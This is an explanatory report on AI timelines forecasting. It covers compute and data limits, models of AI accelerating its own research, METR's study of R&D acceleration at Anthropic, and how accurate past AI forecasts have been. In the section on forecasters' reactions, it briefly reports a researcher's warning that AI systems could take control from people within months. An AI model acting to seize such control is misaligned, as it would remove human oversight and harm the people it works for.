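Data is the hardest limit to quantify. One reader of Cotra's update cited an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text, far fewer than the 22 trillion examples in her report. Developers have since turned to generated text and to environments where models practise tasks. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. These sources can grow with compute and money, but they work best for skills that a computer can check.

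According to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, Epoch AI's study *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, found that developers could probably keep overcoming each of the possible bottlenecks in compute, power and data until 2030. Growth in computing power at today's rates is much less plausible after that, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast a slowdown beginning around 2029. Political opposition could make the slowdown start sooner, since many candidates in the American elections of November 2026 campaigned against data centers.

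The effect of a slowdown around 2030 depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to reach the milestone. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year for four years and 4.5-fold a year after that. If AI needs up to about 20,000 times as much as it has now, it gets there before the slowdown. A million-fold increase takes 6.6 years, compared with 5.6 without the slowdown, and a trillion-fold increase takes almost 16 years, compared with 11. So if AI hasn't reached the milestone by the early 2030s, the chance that it does so in any given year should fall.

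### How much is enough?

All these calculations need a value for the gap, but forecasters disagree about how to estimate it and what the compute should be enough to achieve. Cotra's milestone is a change in economic growth, which also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. *Timelines to Transformative AI* discusses an alternative, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which uses scaling laws to estimate the compute at which a model's writing would be very hard to tell from a person's. This method doesn't rely on comparisons with biology, but a system could be transformative long before it could imitate people that well, or could imitate them that well and still not be useful.

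Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejects biological estimates altogether. He argues that developers don't build AI systems the way evolution built brains, so the compute one process used is a poor guide to how much the other needs. *Bio Anchors* paraphrases him as predicting that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another such estimate putting AGI 30 years away.

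The Chinchilla result shows how basing a projection on the size of the brain can mislead. Cotra had assumed that the data a model needs grows more slowly than its number of parameters, but Chinchilla suggested that the two should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. For a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, that means about 270 times as much data as in Cotra's median, which would delay the brain-like anchors by more than two years at 12-fold annual growth. Yet Chinchilla showed how to train models with less computing power, so it should have brought the date forward. The delay appears only because the anchor fixes the model's size at that of a brain. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* points out that an animal can't easily live twice as long to see twice as much data. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than they would otherwise need to be,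 and a much smaller network trained on more data might perform as well.

Averaging several anchors gives some protection against a bad one. Astral Codex Ten finds that the forecast barely changes with only the medium-horizon anchor, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. But that shows only that the average is close to one of Cotra's own guesses. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman's review of a draft, mainly criticises how the draft combines the anchors.

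Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defends a more limited use in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The evolution anchor is the natural candidate for an upper bound. AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II with about 10²³ FLOP, less than evolution used in a second on Cotra's figures, so developers evidently need far less compute than evolution for some tasks. Cotra gave a 90% chance that evolution's compute or less would be enough. If so, the date would be no later than the mid-2040s, even in the slower column of the table. But the bound also assumes that developers have suitable data and environments for such a large run, and that algorithms keep improving threefold a year for nearly two more decades.

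## How much could AI speed up its own development?

Projections of effective compute usually assume that algorithms will keep improving at a steady rate. But that rate depends on how much research goes into them, and AI now does part of that research. If better AI speeds up research enough to produce still better AI sooner, a gap that would take ten years to close at the current rate might close in two. If it doesn't, progress should slow when growth in compute does, perhaps around 2030, and any milestone that AI hasn't reached by then could be decades away. Much of the difference between forecasts of a few years and forecasts of decades now comes from disagreement about which will happen.

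### A model of the feedback

Economists describe research with a simple formula. Let L be the amount of research effort and S the level of software, meaning how much developers can get out of a given amount of compute. Then

growth rate of S = a × L^λ × S^(−β)

where a is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as much effort only doubles the growth rate, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once software is four times as good, the same effort produces half the growth rate.

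As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Software growth then settles at the rate where the two effects cancel out:

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of S

So software can't keep growing faster unless research effort also grows faster.

AI can supply that effort. The simplest assumption is that L grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with S in the first formula gives

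growth rate of S = a × S^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If they are equal, software improves exponentially. If λ is smaller, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | β | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 29% less time than the last | 20 months |
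| 0.8 | 0.8 | The same time | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 41% more time than the last | 37 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good. In the first row, any number of further doublings would fit into another few weeks, so the formula must stop applying at some point because of some physical or mathematical limit.

Thorstad's examples of falling research productivity show that β is above zero, but acceleration depends on whether β is below λ. Past growth rates can be used to make a rough estimate, because the balance between the two effects means that λ ÷ β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubled every 12 months while software doubled every eight, the ratio would be 1.5 and AI research could accelerate itself. But nobody measures either quantity well. Ho's range for algorithmic progress, from twofold to 50-fold a year,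 could alone change the estimated ratio by a factor of 5.6.

### Experiments need compute

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on the same scarce chips as everything else. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by August 2026 Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. If most of them are waiting for experiments to finish, adding another 30,000 won't speed up research much.

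One way to include this bottleneck comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In this model, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling only the labour raises it by 46%. A hundred times as much labour raises it about 13-fold.

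If experiment compute stays fixed, λ in the feedback model is therefore 0.55, and progress accelerates only if β is below that. If experiment compute could grow as fast as software, the two exponents would add up to 1, and β would only have to be below 1. With a β of 0.7, AI research would accelerate if experiment compute kept pace with software and slow down if it stayed fixed. A slowdown in chip supply would limit both the size of training runs and the number of ideas researchers can test.

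Greenblatt's formula may overestimate the speed-up, because it implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If progress requires certain experiments, the compute needed to run them limits its speed, however many AI researchers a company has. But better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ones and learn more from the results.

### The AI Futures Model

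The AI Futures Project included this last effect, research taste, in the model it published in December 2025. The model simulates a leading AI company over time. Its inputs include the growth of the company's workforce, training compute and experiment compute. Coding labour, from people and AI, and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The results improve the software, which raises effective compute and so makes the next AI better at both coding and research taste.

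Each milestone marks the point where a limit on progress disappears. With an Automated Coder, the company no longer needs people to write code, so progress depends mostly on compute and on people's taste in choosing experiments. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also choose the experiments. If AI's taste improves slowly, years could pass between these two milestones. For each milestone, the model produces a probability distribution over dates and an estimate of how quickly the next one follows.

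Forecasts of the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's programmers, depend on METR's time horizon. A forecaster estimates how long a task such an AI must be able to complete, and a model calculates how much effective compute that would take. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo thought the 80% horizon would have to be three years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The shorter horizon takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which brings the date forward by about six months at his new doubling time of four months, down from 5.5. These changes and newer data moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

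A plain extrapolation would give a later date. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about four hours in early 2026. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take nine doublings, which at four months each would last until early 2029. The forecasting model can give an earlier date because it allows for faster progress as AI helps with research, and for a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially as effective compute increases.

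Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this second assumption is one of the model's main weaknesses. People disagree strongly about it, and it can change the date enormously. It is also unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August the group therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. It prefers the second method, which gave the spring 2028 date at the start of this account.

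Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all of the forecasters shifted to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. By their definition, a company would rather rely on a SAR alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. According to the newsletter thezvi, they also give TED-AI, their nearest equivalent to AGI, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

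They published the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their biggest reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, so the forecast and the study aren't independent evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up research at a leading company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

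*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces a summary of the information METR could see about Anthropic. METR had test scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute and headcount, and records of how much code Anthropic wrote and how much it spent on running agents. METR also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

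METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated without the newest models that scores were rising 1.7 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

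METR combined this result with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff disagreed about how to read the evidence.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's part of the increase is

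0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is a guess about October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The timing of the acceleration is consistent with AI having contributed to it. 80,000 Hours points out that it began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions by having Claude try ten ideas to see which ones worked. But AI companies change many things at once, so the timing alone can't show that AI was the cause.

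METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, training compute, experiment compute or new algorithms. It found no evidence of a significant one, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can't see most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate or the analysis of bottlenecks. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

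Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

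Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead, especially before a stock market listing, but it first published a lower estimate. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, the threshold at which the company has promised stronger safety measures. METR found that this report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its listing that it has reached the factor of two, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

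### How solid is the factor of two?

The public estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the scores. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were unusually low, in which case part of the recent growth was catching up. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which makes Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison.

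The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but for a different reason. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such a run tends to bring a one-off jump that can look like faster growth. If an index normally rises 14 points a year and a single large run adds 8 more, the year's gain is 22 points, or 1.6 times the usual rate, even though the underlying growth hasn't changed. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rule this out, because compute can grow at a steady average rate over several years but still increase in large steps.

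Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that the test scores aren't METR's main reason for believing in the acceleration, just the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the factor of two more seriously. That is some reason to trust the estimate, but readers can't examine that evidence the way they can check the objection.

A change in training methods is another possible explanation. Epoch AI found that two straight lines fitted its data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The change in training could explain this without any AI-run research. But reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, so they can't easily explain the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025.

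All of these figures apply to well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, describes these as tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR doesn't know how much AI's progress on messier work has sped up, and OpenAI's records of its own agents suggest that the tests overstate what AI can do on such work. The index could also understate progress. AI's scores in mathematics have barely accelerated, yet AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

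### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Research improves algorithms but doesn't directly increase training compute. If training compute grows at the same rate as before, algorithms therefore have to improve more than twice as fast to double progress overall. With fivefold annual growth in compute and tenfold algorithmic progress, the required speed-up is

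(2 × ln(5 × 10) − ln 5) ÷ ln 10 ≈ 2.7

This assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, or 2 to 3 after allowing for causes of the acceleration other than AI.

Better algorithms also depend on compute for experiments, not only on researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so a speed-up of two to three times with the same compute requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's best guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

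Cotra compares a tenfold speedup in AI research to researchers living through ten days of work for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not achieve this, because they would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way.

A tenfold uplift would leave very little time before an Automated Coder. In Kokotajlo's August calculation, the speed-up minus one had to grow from 1 to 19. If it started from 9, it would have to double only 1.1 times, which would take less than six months at his doubling time of five months. Kokotajlo's figure covers programming and Cotra's covers all of a researcher's work, so the comparison is inexact, but it helps explain why the AI Futures Project changed its forecast so much.

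Cotra's result also depends heavily on its starting estimate. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, as Ord suggests, the algorithms have to improve only 1.7 times as fast, and the increase in labour needed to start the acceleration falls from about sevenfold to less than threefold.

### What researchers say about themselves

Anthropic's staff gave an estimate close to Cotra's. In informal polls on Slack, those using the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that multiple.

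METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a company doesn't move 12 times as fast just because each employee does some tasks 12 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. In METR's own 2025 experiment, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, but people may still be poor judges of their own productivity.

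Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that AI also leads people to do more low-value work. A researcher who produces 20 charts when one would have been enough is more productive by some measures, but the next model doesn't arrive sooner as a result.

### Labour or spending?

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes how much of the speedup is due to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, each additional chip for experiments becomes more useful, so the company has good reason to buy more. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but experiments use a separate part of the company's compute.

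Under Greenblatt's formula, Anthropic would need about six times as much labour to improve algorithms 2.7 times as fast through labour alone. If experiment compute rises by the same factor as labour, 2.7 times as much of each is enough, and labour contributes 55% of the gain. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% would give AI about 44% of the acceleration, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is less than half.

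It's debatable whether this extra compute should count as an effect of AI, since the company might not have bought it otherwise. But the difference between compute and AI labour matters for a forecast, because AI labour becomes cheaper as software improves and so can feed back on itself, while experiment compute needs factories, electricity and money. If spending produced most of the acceleration, the new pace will last only as long as Anthropic can keep increasing its research compute faster than it used to.

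### How forecasters reacted

METR's study changed the minds of many people who follow AI closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now thinks that forecast was a serious mistake. According to 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt sees the report as strong evidence that superintelligence will arrive within one to two years, and Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build it within a year.

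The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. According to thezvi, he thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to 12 months and wants companies to pause until they have made AI much safer and more secure. His warning is about what could happen on the current path and doesn't include a median date.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects somewhat slower progress. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in an essay on 13 November, Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's sudden progress in mathematics. That progress supports the forecast more strongly for AI research with a clear measure of success, such as making a training run cheaper, than for research taste, which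 a computer can't check.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI research will accelerate so sharply that it produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Comparing that date with a SAR in 2027 overstates the disagreement, because full automation covers far more than AI research. It is fairer to compare Erdil's 20% with the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI, a similar event, before 2028. Erdil's probability is between about a third and a little over half of the group's, even though it covers an extra year.

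### What to watch in 2027

The clearest test before the end of 2027 would be to compare the growth of Anthropic's capability index between October 2026 and October 2027 with the growth of the compute the company uses for research. If AI is accelerating its own development, the index should grow at well over twice the old rate without a matching acceleration in research compute. If the recent gains came mostly from a large training run or some other one-off change, growth should fall back towards the old rate, and forecasts like Erdil's would look more plausible. A rise that closely followed research spending would favour Tadepalli's explanation.

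If the index keeps growing at about twice the old rate, the result will be harder to interpret. It would be strong evidence that AI matters, because ideas become harder to find and AI would have to contribute more and more research to maintain that pace. But it wouldn't show the runaway growth that a SAR in 2027 probably requires.

Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how much compute they devote to AI research, which would make the test possible. It also wants them to report how much of the research AI leads. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. At Anthropic, that share rose from almost nothing at the start of 2026 to 26% in August. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* adds that Claude did at least large chunks of the work in more than 90% of the company's research. None of the measured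 work was fully autonomous. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from these data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This share is easier to follow than the index but less informative, because AI could lead 90% of the tasks while progress still depended on the 10% that people do.

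## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Within a few years, events will settle whether Ege Erdil or the AI Futures Project was closer about 2027 and 2028. Many older forecasts about AI have already come due, and anyone can score those that state a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened. Let p be the probability a forecaster gave an event, and let o be 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

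Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to an event that happens and a 30% chance to one that doesn't. The score is

(0.2² + 0.3²) ÷ 2 = 0.065

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

### Why AGI forecasts have no useful score yet

Forecasts can be scored only on dates that have passed, and AGI forecasts have put little probability on those dates. AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect. A forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001. Both scores are very good, but neither helps much in judging the survey's median date of 2061.

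The arrival of AGI is a single event, so even after the forecast date passes, the outcome will be only weak evidence about whose forecasts to trust. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at 20%. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50% and the explosion happens, his Brier score (lower is better) is 0.25 and Erdil's is 0.64. If it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.25 and 0.04. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should then trust Kokotajlo 2.5 times as much as Erdil in the first case, and Erdil 1.6 times as much as Kokotajlo in the second.

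Forecasters' track records come from nearer-term questions, such as when AI will do a particular task or reach a particular test score. Enough of these questions resolve to calculate average accuracy, but skill at answering them may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

### The early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985, machines were still far from being able to do this. Simon's prediction is the standard example of the field's overconfidence, but one famous failure can't show how accurate AI experts' forecasts are in general.

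In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala took this as weak evidence for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, and concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

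It found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries and applied to 62 predictions. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

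Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of those by futurists and 27% of those by other AI researchers. The groups are small, but "always twenty years away" seems to describe the predictions of AGI researchers and futurists better than those of other AI researchers.

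AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up set of 65 predictions that excludes duplicates and survey results. Only six were made before 1980. In all six, the predicted wait was shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). Simon's optimism was therefore probably typical of people who made predictions then. But people who announce a date in public tend to give one roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey, so a history of famous predictions will make past researchers look more optimistic than they were.

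Many of the predictions also can't be checked yet. The median date in Armstrong and Sotala's original list was 2030, so some people who said "twenty years" around 2010 may still be right.

### What researchers expected in 2016

A fairer test is to check all of a group's predictions. In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) checked their answers six and a half years later and judged that AI had publicly done 10 of the tasks. The researchers' probabilities add up to an expected total of about 9.

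The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore also calculated the score if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, which gives 0.27, or to come 1.5 times sooner, which gives 0.29. Higher Brier scores are worse, so the overall pace the researchers expected was about right.

The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. It managed 10 of the 32, or 31%. A forecaster who knew that total in advance and gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, almost as well as the researchers. Levermore's method makes the researchers' score slightly worse than it should be, though, because it rounds most of their probabilities down.

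The researchers gave eight tasks at least an even chance of being done by then. AI had done four of them: winning at poker, answering factual questions, sorting long lists, and grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects. It hadn't folded laundry or played three kinds of video game. AI had also done six tasks that the researchers had thought less likely than not. Most of these involved language or code, such as writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech, and answering open-ended questions.

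Levermore had to make some debatable judgements because the survey asked what was feasible and laboratories didn't try everything. The forecast itself may sometimes have changed how hard they tried. According to *Atari early*, the organisers of an Angry Birds contest cited the survey on their website as pressure to do better, though AI still missed the forecast date.

The 2022 survey's forecasts look less accurate than those from 2016. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that researchers still put several of the tasks about five years away, including some that ChatGPT could do a few months later and at least one that AI had already done. The commenter concludes that the good result from 2016 was luck. The questionnaire may have caused some of the errors, because Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 whether or not they thought AI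 had achieved it. Someone asked how many years a task will take may assume that AI hasn't done it yet.

### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They forecast 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. The first accuracy results came out in September 2025, when 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chances that each group had assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

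| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82 (lower is better). Answering 50% to everything would have given 0.25. But all four results depend on how fast language models improved, so each group may have made one large mistake rather than four.

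Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They didn't underestimate technology in general. Both groups expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost far more than either group had forecast.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, on which such rules do well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

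The tournament was also meant to show whose long-term views deserve the most trust. So far it hasn't, because people who did well on the resolved questions had much the same views about this century's risks as people who did badly. A question closer to AGI itself, due to be resolved in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

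### A year's progress in three weeks

The LEAP panel made a similar mistake in 2026, over a much shorter period. In a survey that opened on 20 April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam's figure for the same model is four hours.)

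Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight months left in the year takes about 1.2 doublings, or one roughly every seven months, the same as METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. METR had since reported a doubling time of 4.3 months for newer models, which would have given nearly 6 hours by December. The panel was also working from an old record, because METR had tested Mythos Preview in March but hadn't yet published the result.

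The panel's longer-range forecast may also have been too slow. Experts gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance for 2028. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, which has a 50% horizon of about a working week, its 80% horizon was already close to eight hours in September 2026. This is a rough estimate because METR measured Astra on a different set of tasks.

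### Mathematics

The largest errors are in mathematics. In 2016, the median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of generating and proving theorems fit for top journals by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. For winning the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for American undergraduates, the median researcher gave AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051.

The 2023 survey was hardly better. Researchers gave 33 of its 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The other six included proving publishable theorems and solving a long-standing problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Researchers expected AI to do these about twenty years after it could write a bestselling novel, so in 2043 at the earliest.

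Progress soon outpaced these forecasts. Grace and colleagues note that in April 2024, AI still trailed people at competition mathematics, according to the AI Index, a widely read annual report. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the Olympiad, and AI systems reached gold the following summer. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Researchers in 2023 had expected a result like this to take at least twenty years, but it took three. They had also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before such a result, and that gap proved wrong too.

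The Riemann hypothesis was one of many successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder's December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. On a strict reading, though, the 2016 milestone could still be unmet, because it also requires AI to come up with the theorems, and people had posed these problems long before.

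Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody should try to predict. They distinguished "grind", which is progress from steady work and money, from insight, which arrives unpredictably. Engineers can forecast grind fairly well. Mathematicians seldom guess when someone will solve a great problem, because they expect it to need a new idea. The surprise probably came because AI turned part of this insight into grind. Since a computer can check formal proofs, a model can make huge numbers of attempts. Forecasters who judged the task by how hard people find it had no reason to expect that.

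### AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project have published forecasts in more checkable detail than almost anyone else, and have revised their dates in public. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how a fictional company might automate its coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year.

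The year 2027 was the group's mode, the single most likely year, but many readers took it as the median. The group's medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total reaches 50%.

| Date | Forecast or assessment |
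|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario set in 2027, with later medians |
| December 2025 | Median for an Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) |
| February 2026 | Progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Median for an Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace; dates slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) likely in 2027 |

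The December revision looked larger than it was because people confused the mode with the median. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the new dates in the early 2030s with 2027. Kokotajlo said the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still".

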